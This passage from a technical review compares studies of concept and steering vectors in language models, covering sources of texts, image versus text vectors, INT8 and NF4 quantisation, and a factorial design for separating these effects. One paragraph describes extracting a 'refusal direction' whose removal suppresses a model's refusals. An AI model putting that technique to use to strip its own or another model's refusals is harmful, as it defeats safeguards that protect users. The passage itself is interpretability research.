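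Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the desired behaviour to A or B, so the vector shouldn't simply encode one letter. Even so, some datasets were easier to steer when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the letters in the training questions doesn't solve this, because the imbalance is in how individual questions respond to steering.

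They also extracted vectors with a plain prompt and applied them when a user or system message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets whose vectors steered well with the plain prompt usually had vectors that steered well with the changed prompt too, but the effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen.

Braun and colleagues reported that steering vectors behave similarly whichever type of training prompt is used. All seven types they tested shifted answers in the intended direction on average, but 29 to 43 per cent of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. This similarity in steering doesn't contradict the low cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types, since different directions can have the same effect on the output.

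Braun et al. also found a partial explanation for the differences between datasets. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. The follow-up showed that datasets with this property also need fewer questions to produce a stable vector. All of Braun et al.'s results come from one model and from questions with two possible answers.

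In these studies, each dataset covers one behaviour with one set of questions written by another language model. If steering works badly for a behaviour, the model may not represent it as a single direction, or the questions may express it poorly. Telling these explanations apart requires several collections of texts about the same concept.

### Changing the author of the texts

Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash, write stories for every concept. They extracted vectors from one model's stories and used them to classify the other's. The median AUROC over all concepts was between 0.993 and 0.998, depending on which model read the stories. An AUROC of 0.993 means that a story with the concept would score lower than one with its opposite in 7 of 1,000 random pairs. When they left out one language or genre during extraction, the medians were at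 least 0.997.

These vectors' ability to classify stories clearly doesn't depend on one author's habits. But the test is a weak check on direction, because even unstable vectors from eight stories per pole had separated new stories well. Values this close to 1 also make it hard to tell a good vector from a slightly better one.

Both authors also worked from the same one-sentence description of each contrast. The description for reward hacking contrasts an agent that works towards the intended goal with one that exploits the reward system. A research group that defined reward hacking differently could obtain a different vector from the same two authors. The test therefore shows that vectors transfer between authors who share a definition, but it doesn't show that they transfer between studies.

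### Changing text to images

Replacing stories with pictures is a larger change. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both text and images. They used stories written by three language models and four collections of images: two of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), one of synthetic portraits and one of synthetic scenes. They followed the pipeline of Sofroniew and colleagues, including subtracting the mean over all emotions (here six), but for images they averaged over all image tokens.

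Within each model, text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. If centring makes the six vectors in each set add up to zero, the 36 dot products between the two sets also add up to zero. If the vectors also have similar lengths and the six matching pairs have an average cosine of *m*, the 30 mismatched pairs average about −*m*/5, which is −0.03 to −0.06 here. The text vector for fear is therefore closer to the image vector for fear than it is, on average, to the other image vectors, but the two fear vectors are still about 72 to 81 degrees apart.

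The vectors nevertheless had similar effects. Xing and colleagues added them to the activations at the image tokens while a model processed an image of a face, then measured how likely the model was to name each emotion. In Qwen3-VL, the image vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43. Text vectors produced similar changes, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

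The source also affected how the emotions were arranged. The median correlation between RDMs was 0.95 for two models with the same source, but 0.66 for one model with two different sources. In vectors from RAF-DB, disgust was closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas in vectors from other sources, disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise.

With six emotions, an RDM has only 15 entries, so individual correlations are imprecise. The median for different sources also includes text pairs, image pairs and mixed pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the author. Still, the comparison shows that RDMs from two models on the same material can correlate more strongly than RDMs from one model on different material.

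### How shared texts can create agreement

In Jeong's comparison of twelve small models, every model read the same passages. So the correlations between the RDMs of five model families (0.74 to 0.92, mean 0.83) may partly reflect how the passages relate to one another rather than how the emotions do.

Suppose the passages about guilt and sadness both describe a funeral, while the passage about pride describes a graduation. Any competent model will represent the shared setting, so guilt and sadness will be close together in every model's RDM, even if the models differ in how they represent the general relation between guilt and sadness.

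A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each entry of an RDM is the sum of three independent parts, one from the emotions, one from the passages and one specific to the model. Two models that read the same passages share the first two parts, while models that read different passages share only the first. If the emotions account for 40 per cent of the variance among the entries, the passages for 43 per cent and the model for 17 per cent, the correlation between models is 0.83 with the same passages and 0.40 with different ones. Other divisions also give 0.83 with the same passages, including 80 per cent for the emotions and 3 per cent for the passages, so Jeong's correlations don't determine which division is correct.

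A permutation test doesn't help either, because shuffling the labels of one RDM breaks the match between passages as well as the match between emotions.

The number of passages makes a large difference here, and Jeong's paper is inconsistent about it. The main text mentions several passages per emotion, averaged before centring, but the appendix mentions 21 emotion-labelled passages, which would be one per category. If that is the full number, the vector for guilt comes from the final token of a single passage, and the data cannot separate guilt from the passage's other content. Even three passages per emotion, the number in Jeong's first study, would average out little of their other content.

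The same caution applies to Jeong's comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The RDMs of the two versions correlated at 0.918 to 0.985 in the five families. This is good evidence that instruction tuning changed little in how each model processes those passages, but it doesn't establish whether the arrangement of emotions in other texts also stayed the same.

### A control with different texts for each model

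A split of the texts can measure how much agreement comes from sharing them. For each emotion, the researcher divides the passages at random into halves A and B, then computes one RDM per half in each model. With two models, this gives four RDMs and three kinds of comparison:

- Different models, same half: this corresponds to Jeong's design and includes the effect of shared texts.
- Different models, different halves: the texts can no longer create agreement through peculiarities of individual passages.
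- Same model, different halves: this is the self-agreement of each model's RDM.

For example, suppose two models correlate at 0.80 on the same half and at 0.50 on different halves. Sharing the texts then added 0.30 to the correlation. The 0.50 may understate how similarly the models arrange emotions, because each RDM comes from a separate and limited sample. If the self-agreements are 0.55 and 0.60, the correction for attenuation gives 0.50/√(0.55 × 0.60) = 0.87. The models would then agree almost as well as the samples allow, which would support Jeong's conclusion. If the correlation on different halves were only 0.20, the corrected value would be 0.35, and most of the original agreement would come from the texts. The correction is approximate for rank correlations, so it is best to repeat the split many times and report the uncorrected values too.

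Jeong did not run this control. It requires at least two passages per emotion, and many more for precise results, but each additional passage requires only one pass through each model. The halves should also differ in more than their sentences. If one author wrote all the passages and set every story about guilt in a family, both halves of a random split would still link guilt with family. Giving each model passages by a different author, with settings varied independently of the emotion, would remove more of the agreement that is unrelated to the emotions.

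## Differences in numerical precision

In three studies where every version of a model read the same texts, rounding the weights to 8 bits rotated concept vectors by less than 9 degrees. Rounding to 4 bits rotated them by up to 19 degrees. Jeong found much larger changes at 8 bits, but in a comparison where each version wrote its own stories.

### How INT8 and NF4 round

To compute one number of a layer's output, the model multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight and adds the products. In an invented example with the activation (0.2, −0.8, 60) and the weights (0.12, −0.05, 0.30), the first two products add up to 0.064, and the third is 18.

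INT8 turns the largest weight, 0.30, into 127. One step is then 0.30/127 = 0.00236, and the other two weights become 51 and −21. LLM.int8(), the INT8 method in the widely used library bitsandbytes, also rounds the activation so that the graphics card can multiply whole numbers. With one scale for all three coordinates, an activation step would be 60/127 = 0.47, so 0.2 would become 0 and −0.8 would become −2 steps, or −0.94. The first two products would then add up to 0.047, 27 per cent too low.

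The 60 in this example is an outlier. In language models, activations are far larger in a few dimensions than in the rest, and one such dimension makes the steps too coarse for all the others. LLM.int8() therefore picks out the coordinates above a threshold (6 by default), multiplies them separately in 16 bits and adds the result. For the two remaining coordinates, the step size is now 0.8/127 = 0.0063, so they become 32 and −127. The whole-number products add up to 51 × 32 + 21 × 127 = 4,299, and multiplying by the two step sizes gives 0.064 again.

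NF4 divides each block of weights (usually 64) by the largest absolute value in the block and rounds each result to the nearest of 16 fixed values between −1 and 1. The positive values are roughly 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.56, 0.72 and 1. In the example, dividing by 0.30 gives 0.40, −0.17 and 1, and the nearest NF4 values are 0.44, −0.18 and 1. Multiplying these by 0.30 gives 0.132, −0.055 and 0.30. The first two products then add up to 0.071, which is 11 per cent too high.

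NF4 leaves the activations in 16 bits, so outliers don't make the activations' rounding steps coarser. But an outlier still magnifies any error in the weight it multiplies. If the third weight were off by 0.01, the output would be off by 0.6. In a real model, each output number is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

### Which studies also rounded activations

The studies disagree about whether INT8 rounds only the weights or also the activations, which depends on the software. Makarov writes that LLM.int8() multiplies most activation columns in 8 bits. Bhandari and Wade also used bitsandbytes and refer to LLM.int8(), but describe their INT8 setting as weight-only, with activations in 16 bits throughout. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also class LLM.int8() as a weight-only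 method.

Makarov's description matches the library's standard 8-bit option. The confusion may arise because the residual stream stays in 16 bits, and LLM.int8() only rounds a temporary copy of the activation as it enters each multiplication. If Bhandari and Wade used the standard option, their INT8 vectors withstood rounding of both weights and activations, so their main result stands. But their INT8 and NF4 versions would then differ both in the number of bits and in whether activations were rounded.

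Jeong does not name the INT8 library he used, and says only that the script for the 16-bit vectors was a copy of the INT8 script with one setting changed. He may have used LLM.int8(), or a simpler method that does not treat outliers separately and could distort activations more.

### Vectors from the same texts

The table gives the cosine similarity between each quantised model's vectors and those of the unquantised model, which ran in 16 bits.

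| Study | Concepts | Models | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and Wade | Sentiment, reasoning length | Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.989–0.998 | 0.945–0.990 |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Refusal | Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.990–0.996 | Not tested |
| Makarov | Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, Granite-3.1-2B | At least 0.9998 | 0.993–0.996 |

Bhandari and Wade tested four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B. They extracted a vector for reasoning length from pairs of verbose and terse texts in all four models, and one for sentiment from pairs of positive and negative texts in all but Gemma. In each of five repetitions with fresh pairs, they computed a separate difference of means at the middle layer for every version of each model.

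In all 21 reported comparisons, the INT8 vector was closer to the 16-bit vector than the NF4 vector was, and the INT8 and NF4 vectors were the furthest apart. This is the order to expect if the two formats cause unrelated errors. If both errors are perpendicular to the 16-bit vector and to each other, the cosine between the INT8 and NF4 vectors is the product of their cosines with the 16-bit vector, so it is lower than either.

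The models differed more at 4 bits than at 8. Llama's NF4 vectors had the lowest cosines, from 0.945 to 0.962 (16 to 19 degrees). Gemma's had the highest, from 0.988 to 0.990 (8 to 9 degrees), though this range covers only reasoning length. Bhandari and Wade note that Llama's reasoning length was also the hardest to steer without losing accuracy, and they suggest that models with fragile steering are also more sensitive to quantisation. Four models are too few to establish that.

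They also tested whether quantisation increased the loss of accuracy caused by steering sentiment. For each version of a model, they found the steering strength that produced a matched change in sentiment, then measured the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over three models, the loss under INT8 was 0.010 smaller than at 16 bits. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.026 smaller to 0.007 larger, within the equivalence margin of 0.03 that they had set in advance. For NF4, the interval was too wide to support equivalence. They treat both results as descriptive because they had planned to pool twelve combinations of model and behaviour but had only three.

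Chhabra and Khalili studied the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They computed it from 128 requests of each kind at many layers and token positions, then kept the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused it when added. The selected layer and position stayed the same under LLM.int8() and under AWQ, a method that uses activations to decide which weights need the most protection. If rounding had changed which layer was selected, a small change in activations could have caused a large change in the vector. The AWQ vectors had cosines of 0.994 and 0.996 with the originals. The paper gives a compression rate of 50 per cent for every method, which for AWQ would mean 8 bits rather than its usual 4.

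Pruning, which sets weights to zero, changed the refusal direction much more. The cosines for five pruned models ranged from 0.337 to 0.902. In every model except the one at 0.902, the selected layer or token position had also changed, so those four cosines compare vectors from different places in the model. Chhabra and Khalili read the low cosines as a drastic shift in the refusal direction, but some of that shift may be due to the change in layer or position.

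### How large the effect is compared with new texts

Makarov measured how far quantisation moved the activations themselves, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. The mean activations moved by 2 to 3 per cent of their length under INT8 and by 7 to 11 per cent under NF4. The difference of means moved by 11 to 13 per cent under NF4.

That is a small change for a difference between two means. Suppose two mean activations have length 10 and differ by a vector of length 2. If rounding moved each mean by 0.9 in unrelated directions, the difference would move by 0.9 × √2 = 1.27, or 64 per cent of its length. Makarov's figures suggest that rounding instead moves both means in much the same way, so most of the error cancels. How much must have cancelled depends on the length of his difference vector relative to the means.

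His cosines are higher than those of Bhandari and Wade, possibly because he averaged over so many comments. Averaging reduces the part of the rounding error that varies from text to text. The models and concepts also differ, so this explanation is uncertain.

To compare the effect of rounding with that of the choice of texts, Makarov also refitted his steering maps at full precision on random samples of 80 per cent of the comments. Most of these maps are refinements of the difference of means, and NF4 moved their average push about as far as it moved the difference of means itself. INT8 moved the maps no further than the resampling did, while NF4 moved them two to four times as far. But samples that share most of their comments understate the effect of using new ones. For *N* independent points with variance *σ*² each, the mean of an 80 per cent sample differs from the full mean with variance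 (1/0.8 − 1)*σ*²/*N* = 0.25*σ*²/*N*. The means of two separate samples of *N* points differ with variance 2*σ*²/*N*, which is eight times as large, so they lie √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far apart. On that scale, replacing all the comments would move a vector roughly as far as rounding the weights to 4 bits, even with 2,000 comments on each side, since the NF4 shift was 0.7 to 1.5 times the shift that entirely new comments would cause.

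Vectors extracted at full precision also worked in the quantised models. For the difference of means and two of his three clustered maps, Makarov found no significant difference in toxicity between maps transferred to the NF4 model and maps refitted on it, after correcting for multiple tests. The confidence intervals rule out an increase from transfer greater than 14 per cent of the toxicity that remains with the difference of means. The exception was the third clustered map, which was unstable even at full precision, where changing only the random seed moved it as far as NF4 did. Refitting it left more toxicity than transferring it in four of six comparisons.

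### Changes in ability are a separate matter

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how far quantisation turns a model's concept vectors. In the study by Bhandari and Wade, Mistral's vectors hardly moved, but its accuracy on GSM8K without steering fell from 0.545 at 16 bits to 0.480 under INT8 and 0.365 under NF4. A second set of runs gave nearly the same figures. Llama's accuracy fell only from 0.863 to 0.842 under NF4, yet its vectors changed more than Mistral's.

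NF4 also made the unsteered output of both of Makarov's models more toxic, by 12 per cent in Granite and 8 per cent in Gemma, although only the increase in Granite remained significant after correction. If a steered quantised model produces more toxic text than the original, the cause may be quantisation rather than the vector. Comparing each version with its own unsteered output separates the effect of steering from that of quantisation.

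A change in the model's ability affects the vectors more when the model writes the texts they are extracted from. If it has become worse at writing, its stories may express an emotion less clearly.

### Two routes from precision to a vector

When the texts are fixed, precision can affect a concept vector only through the activations. If rounding shifts the mean activation by δ₊ on texts with the concept and by δ₋ on texts without it, the vector changes by δ₊ − δ₋. Any shift common to both sets of texts cancels, and the studies in the table show that the remainder is usually small.

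When the model writes the text, rounding can also change the words. Suppose a model has begun a story with "She opened the" and gives "door" a score of 5.00 and "letter" a score of 4.99. If rounding raises the score for "letter" to 5.01 and leaves the score for "door" unchanged, greedy decoding chooses "letter" instead, and the two versions of the model continue different stories. Their concept vectors then come from activations on different words, so the vectors can differ greatly even if rounding would hardly have changed the activations on either story.

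Such divergence is common even between the two 16-bit formats that Du and colleagues compared. Makarov provides further indirect evidence. He steered with two methods whose average pushes differed by at most 3 per cent. At one strength, the two methods gave identical 50-token continuations for only 54 per cent of prompts in Gemma and 46 per cent in Granite.

Jeong took the activation from token 128 of a full-length story. If half of the stories diverge within 50 tokens and the rest keep diverging at the same rate, only 0.5^(128/50), or 17 per cent, are still identical at token 128. The actual share may be quite different, since Makarov used other models and changed the steering at one layer rather than the precision. Still, most of Jeong's INT8 stories had probably diverged from the 16-bit versions by token 128.

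Quantisation can change a concept vector by changing the stories the model writes. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding error can change which one is chosen and so lead to a different story, much as drawing a new random sample would. Averaging over more stories reduces this effect. But if the INT8 model consistently writes blander or more repetitive stories, averaging over more of them won't remove the resulting change in the vector.

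### What could explain the correlations of 0.215 and 0.527

Quantisation probably changed the stories in Jeong's comparison, which he calls the cleanest possible isolation of the quantisation effect because he kept all eight settings of his generation pipeline the same. The rank correlations between the RDMs, 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama, therefore probably reflect the effect of rounding on the text as well as on the activations. His conclusion that quantisation "fundamentally rearranges" the emotions in Mistral doesn't follow from them.

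The difference in measure probably explains little. The largest rotation at INT8 in the table is 8.5 degrees, and a random rotation of that size hardly changes an RDM if the error spreads over all 4,096 dimensions. Even if the error spread over only 60 dimensions, the RDMs before and after would still correlate at about 0.96, assuming the cosines between emotions vary as much as in Jeong's comprehension-based vectors for Mistral. At that angle, only errors that line up with the differences between emotions could lower the correlation much further.

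Sampling noise could have a much larger effect once the stories differ. Suppose the INT8 and 16-bit stories are independent samples, and rounding has no other effect. Let *r* be the self-agreement of the vectors, and let their errors spread evenly over *d* dimensions. The cosine between two emotions is then *r* times its true value plus a random error with variance (1 − *r*²)/*d*. If the true cosines have standard deviation *s*, the two RDMs have an expected correlation of about

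*r*²*s*²/(*r*²*s*² + (1 − *r*²)/*d*).

The table takes *s* = 0.093 from the same comprehension-based vectors and the noise level (*N*/*S* = 10.6) from the eight-story experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues. It uses the numbers of stories possible in Jeong's two papers, which are 50 or ten per emotion as described, or five if the repeated prompts produced duplicates. The figure of 60 dimensions is based on Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate for Llama 3.1 8B.

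| Distinct stories per emotion | Self-agreement *r* | Expected correlation, *d* = 60 | Expected correlation, *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Different stories alone could lower the correlation as far as Jeong observed, or hardly at all, depending on how widely the errors spread. The calculation probably overstates the noise, because greedy stories from the same prompt share their first words and often their plot. It also uses a noise level and a spread of cosines from other experiments. Jeong could have replaced these guesses with a measurement by extracting the 16-bit vectors twice from different prompts. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether 0.215 is low for this pipeline.

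The difference between the two models is weak evidence for the text route. When both models read fixed texts, Llama's vectors were more sensitive to NF4 than Mistral's, so if rounding acted mainly through the activations, Llama should have changed more in Jeong's experiment. Instead, Mistral changed more. Under INT8, Mistral's mathematical ability also fell by 6.5 percentage points, while Llama's rose by about one. If a model's output changes more, the stories it writes should change more too. But this argument rests on two models, and it compares emotions at 8 bits with sentiment and reasoning length at 4 bits.

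Emotions may also be more sensitive to rounding than sentiment or reasoning length, and Jeong's unnamed INT8 method may have been cruder than LLM.int8(). He ran the INT8 models on a 12 GB desktop graphics card and, apparently, the 16-bit models on a rented 48 GB card, and changing the card can by itself change greedy text. No study has isolated any of these causes. The text route combined with few distinct stories is the most plausible explanation, because it accounts for a large change without contradicting the three studies that used fixed texts. Having both versions of each model read the same saved stories would show how much of the change remains without the text route.

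## Designing a factorial experiment that separates the sources

When Jeong rounded the weights of Mistral 7B, this may have changed both the stories the model wrote and its activations on any given story. A single correlation can't show how much each change contributed, but a factorial experiment can if each version of the model reads the stories that both versions wrote.

A factor is anything the experimenter varies, such as precision, and its levels are the settings, such as 16-bit and INT8. A factorial design tests combinations of levels from several factors, and each combination is called a cell.

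### Why one change at a time is not enough

Jeong advises anyone comparing emotion-vector studies to change one factor at a time. This avoids confounds, but it measures each factor's effect only at the baseline settings of the others.

Chat template and token position interact if the effect of the template depends on the token position. Suppose that adding a template turns a vector by 40 degrees if the pipeline takes the last token, but only by 10 degrees if it averages over the whole story. Researchers would then report that templates matter a lot or a little depending on which method they normally use, and each would be right about their own baseline.

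Let *v*₀₀ be the baseline vector, *v*₁₀ and *v*₀₁ the vectors after changing only the first or only the second factor, and *v*₁₁ the vector after changing both. The interaction is

(*v*₁₁ − *v*₀₁) − (*v*₁₀ − *v*₀₀),

which is the difference between the first factor's effects at the two levels of the second. An experiment that changes one thing at a time never produces *v*₁₁, so it can't estimate the interaction however many texts it uses.

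Changing one factor sometimes fails to separate two explanations. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines steering vectors for multiple-choice questions, which might push a model towards an answer's meaning, its letter or its row. Changing which answer each letter labels doesn't separate letter from row, because A still labels the first row. The study therefore crossed six assignments of meanings, three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, which gave 108 conditions for each vector and test pair. It counted a condition only if the model scored at least 80 per cent without steering, because if a model misreads the labels, its choices don't show what the vector does.

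### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a choice made after seeing the results can favour one answer.

1. State the claim, including the network and the concepts. An example is "INT8 changes Mistral 7B's emotion vectors mainly by changing the stories it writes".
2. Choose the factors that the claim mentions, and levels that people use in practice. Hold every other setting fixed and record it.
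3. Fix the measure. For vectors within one network this means the layer, the token position, the reference mean and whether to scale vectors to length 1.
4. Decide what a replicate is. It should renew everything that could have turned out differently, such as the prompts and the random seeds.
5. Cross the factors, so that every level of one occurs with every level of the others, with the same number of replicates in each cell.
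6. Estimate the effect of each factor, the interactions and the error.
7. Report the size of every term and its uncertainty, and publish the texts and the vector for each cell and replicate. Other researchers can then compute a different measure.

### Separating the writer from the reader

In a model such as Mistral, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A researcher can therefore save a story with its prompt and run both through the model again, and the activations should match those from the original generation, apart from small numerical differences. The researcher can also run them through the other version of the model, which makes the precision used to generate the text and the precision used to extract the activations two separate factors. It is best to extract activations from saved stories for all four combinations, so that the software processes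 the text the same way in each.

The table gives invented mean vectors for one emotion, with only two coordinates.

| | 16-bit reader | INT8 reader |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by the 16-bit writer | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.02) |
| Stories by the INT8 writer | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.66, 0.64) |

The usual model for such data treats each vector as a sum. For writer *i*, reader *j* and replicate *k*,

*v*ᵢⱼₖ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ,

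where *μ* is the grand mean, *a*ᵢ the effect of the writer, *b*ⱼ the effect of the reader, *c*ᵢⱼ their interaction and *e*ᵢⱼₖ the error. Every term is a vector. The effects of each factor add up to zero over its levels, and so do the interactions along every row and column.

The grand mean is (0.835, 0.315). The mean for the 16-bit writer is (0.99, 0.01), so its effect, the difference from the grand mean, is (0.155, −0.305). The effect of the INT8 writer is the opposite, (−0.155, 0.305). The same calculation for the readers gives (0.015, −0.015) and (−0.015, 0.015). Adding the first cell's writer and reader effects to the grand mean gives a predicted vector of (1.005, −0.005). The actual vector is (1.00, 0.00), which leaves an interaction of (−0.005, 0.005).

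The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared distances between all the vectors and the grand mean. With *n* replicates in each of the four cells, it splits exactly:

Σ|*v*ᵢⱼₖ − *μ*|² = 2*n*Σ|*a*ᵢ|² + 2*n*Σ|*b*ⱼ|² + *n*Σ|*c*ᵢⱼ|² + Σ|*e*ᵢⱼₖ|².

Expanding the left-hand side also gives products such as *a*ᵢ·*b*ⱼ. They cancel in the sum over all cells because the effects of each factor add up to zero. The effects themselves need not be perpendicular, but every cell needs the same number of vectors. With *n* = 1 and no error term, the example gives:

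| Term | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.4682 | 99.57% |
| Reader | 0.0018 | 0.38% |
| Interaction | 0.0002 | 0.04% |
| Total | 0.4702 | 100% |

If real data looked like this, quantisation would change the vector almost entirely through the stories. The shares apply only to the levels in the experiment. NF4 changes activations more than INT8 does, so including it could increase the reader's share.

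The interaction is small. Switching the reader from 16-bit to INT8 moves the vector by (−0.02, 0.02) on the 16-bit writer's stories and by (−0.04, 0.04) on the INT8 writer's. Adding the effects of changing one role at a time from the 16-bit baseline would predict (0.68, 0.62) for the cell with INT8 in both roles, instead of (0.66, 0.64).

This invented model could produce both of the conflicting results described at the start of the discussion of precision. A study that gives both versions the same 16-bit stories compares the two cells in the top row, which have a cosine of 0.9998. A study in which each version reads its own stories compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, which have a cosine of 0.72. Bhandari and Wade made the first kind of comparison and Jeong made the second, although Jeong compared RDMs. No published study seems to have filled all four cells.

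Steering experiments have a similar pair of factors, the precision at which a vector is extracted and the precision at which it is applied. Bhandari and Wade steered each version of a model with its own vector, so the two precisions changed together. They left applying the 16-bit vector to the quantised models for later work. Makarov tested one of the missing combinations, for toxicity, by transferring full-precision maps to NF4 models.

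### Why pairwise similarities do not add up

Similarity scores can't be partitioned in the same way, because the effects of separate changes don't generally sum to the effect of making both, even without an interaction. In the example, 1 minus the cosine with the baseline cell is 0.0002 after changing the reader, 0.241 after changing the writer and 0.282 after changing both. The separate changes sum to 0.241, and the interaction accounts for about half of the gap between that and 0.282. Without the interaction, changing both would still give 0.261.

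A similarity score measures how far a vector moved but not in which direction. If two changes each turn a vector by 30 degrees, each gives a cosine of 0.87 with the original. Together they might turn it by 60 degrees, for a cosine of 0.5, or cancel, for a cosine of 1. Correlations between RDMs, including the four contrasts that Jeong reports for Mistral and Llama, have the same limitation.

The scores for all pairs of cells together are enough to separate the sources. *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance* (Anderson, 2001), written for ecologists who compare communities of species, uses this fact. The sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points, divided by the number of points, equals the total sum of squares. In the example, the six squared distances add up to 1.8808, and dividing by 4 gives 0.4702. To find the writer's part, we first add the squared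 distances for the two pairs with the same writer, 0.0008 and 0.0032, and divide by the two cells per writer, which gives 0.0020. The rest of the total, 0.4682, is the writer's part.

This calculation can also use cosines, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cosine). But scaling each vector to length 1 can create an interaction between effects that were additive before, so the choice of whether to scale belongs in step 3.

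Vectors from different networks have no common coordinates, so to compare networks we can replace each cell's vector in the model above with its list of RDM entries and include network as a factor. If we replace the entries with their ranks, subtract the mean rank and scale the list to length 1, the squared distance between two lists is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is Spearman's correlation. We can therefore partition the variation among the factors from a table of correlations, but only if the table covers every pair of cells.

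The same response is useful within one network if layer is a factor, though it misses any rotation common to all the concept vectors.

### What the replicates have to add

With one vector per cell, the partition has no error term. The reader's 0.0018 could then come from INT8 or from which stories happened to be sampled, and the interaction can't be distinguished from noise. Replicates make it possible to estimate the noise, but rereading the same stories with the same version doesn't count as a replicate.

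Each replicate should begin with a new set of prompts. Each version of the model writes its own stories from these prompts, at a temperature above 0 and with new seeds, and both versions read all of the stories. Each prompt set then yields a complete 2×2 table.

Both readers should have the same stories, to reduce noise in the comparison between them. A vector of length 1 from a pipeline with a self-agreement of 0.95 has an expected squared error of about 0.05. If each cell had its own stories, noise alone would add about 0.05 to each of the three sums of squares, which is 28 times the reader's sum of squares, 0.0018. When the readers share stories, most of the error from the stories cancels in their comparison. The writers can't share stories, but they can share prompts, which removes part of the noise from their comparison.

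Prompt sets also make it easy to test an effect, such as that of the writer's precision. For each set, we subtract the mean vector for the 16-bit writer from the mean vector for the INT8 writer. Swapping the two labels within a set flips the sign of this difference, and if precision had no effect, both signs would be equally likely. We therefore compute the squared length of the average difference for every combination of signs, and count how often it is at least as large as the value we observed.

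With *m* prompt sets there are 2ᵐ combinations of signs, but reversing all the signs leaves the length unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᵐ. This is 0.06 for five sets, 0.03 for six and 0.002 for ten. Bhandari and Wade's matched design would suit this test well, but with five repetitions per model the p-value could not fall below 0.06.

For designs without such matching, Anderson's method calculates the ratio of the sum of squares between groups to the sum within groups, each divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences it contains). It then shuffles the group labels, recalculates the ratio, and obtains the p-value as in the Mantel test. Anderson recommends at least 1,000 shuffles for a test at the 5 per cent level and 5,000 at the 1 per cent level. In general, interactions have no exact permutation test, but there are approximate ones.

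One has to shuffle the same units that the experimenter assigned. In one of Anderson's examples, plants and animals on an oyster farm colonised wooden panels fixed in pairs to sticks. To test the effects of panel size and time, Anderson kept the two panels of each stick together when shuffling, because they share their surroundings. Stories from one prompt should stay together in the shuffle for the same reason.

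Anderson also warns that the test responds to differences in spread. If the INT8 model's stories are more varied than the 16-bit model's, the test may indicate a difference even though the mean vectors agree. Stevens and Oksanen repeat this warning in *adonis {vegan}*, the documentation for an R function that carries out the partition, and point to a companion function, betadisper, for comparing the spread within groups.

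### Eight factors in sixteen cells

A pipeline for generating stories has many more than two settings. An experiment might vary eight factors at two levels each: the wording of the request, the decoding rule, the length limit, the chat template, the precision, the token position, the layer and the reference mean. Crossing them fully takes 2⁸ = 256 cells. With 20 emotions and 50 stories per emotion, separate stories for every cell would mean 256,000 stories.

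Most of that effort goes into interactions between three or more factors. Of the 255 degrees of freedom in a design with 256 runs, 8 go to the effects of single factors (main effects), 28 to interactions between two factors, and the other 219 to these higher-order interactions, as ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* points out. Because higher-order interactions are usually small, fractional designs run only some of the cells, although certain effects can then no longer be told apart.

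If the cells are badly chosen, even main effects become inseparable. In an example from Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), a chemist lowers the temperature from 250 to 200 degrees and raises the catalyst from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent in the same runs, so the change in yield could be due to either change. Changing eight pipeline settings together makes their effects inseparable in the same way.

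The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lists a resolution IV design for eight factors in 16 runs. A design's resolution describes which effects are mixed together. At resolution III, main effects are mixed with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are separate from two-factor interactions, but these interactions are mixed with one another. At resolution V, all main effects and two-factor interactions are separate from each other.

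One way to build the 16-run design is to code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1. Four factors, A to D, take all 16 combinations. The codes of the other four are products:

E = BCD, F = ACD, G = ABC, H = ABD.

In a run where B, C and D are +1, −1 and −1, for example, E is +1. The estimated effect of E therefore includes the interaction between B, C and D, which we assume is small. The product AB always equals CG, DH and EF, so the design gives one combined estimate for these four interactions. The 28 two-factor interactions form seven such groups of four.

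Suppose each cell has one vector and every vector has the same noise variance σ². Changing one factor at a time takes nine cells, a baseline and one for each of the eight factors. Each effect is then the difference between two vectors, with variance 2σ². In the 16-cell design, each main effect is the difference between the mean of eight vectors and the mean of the other eight, so its variance is σ²/8 + σ²/8 = σ²/4.

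| Design | Cells | Variance of a main effect | Interactions between two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 9 | 2σ² | Not estimated |
| Resolution IV fraction | 16 | σ²/4 | Seven groups of four |
| Resolution V fraction | 64 | σ²/16 | All separate |
| Full design | 256 | σ²/64 | All separate |

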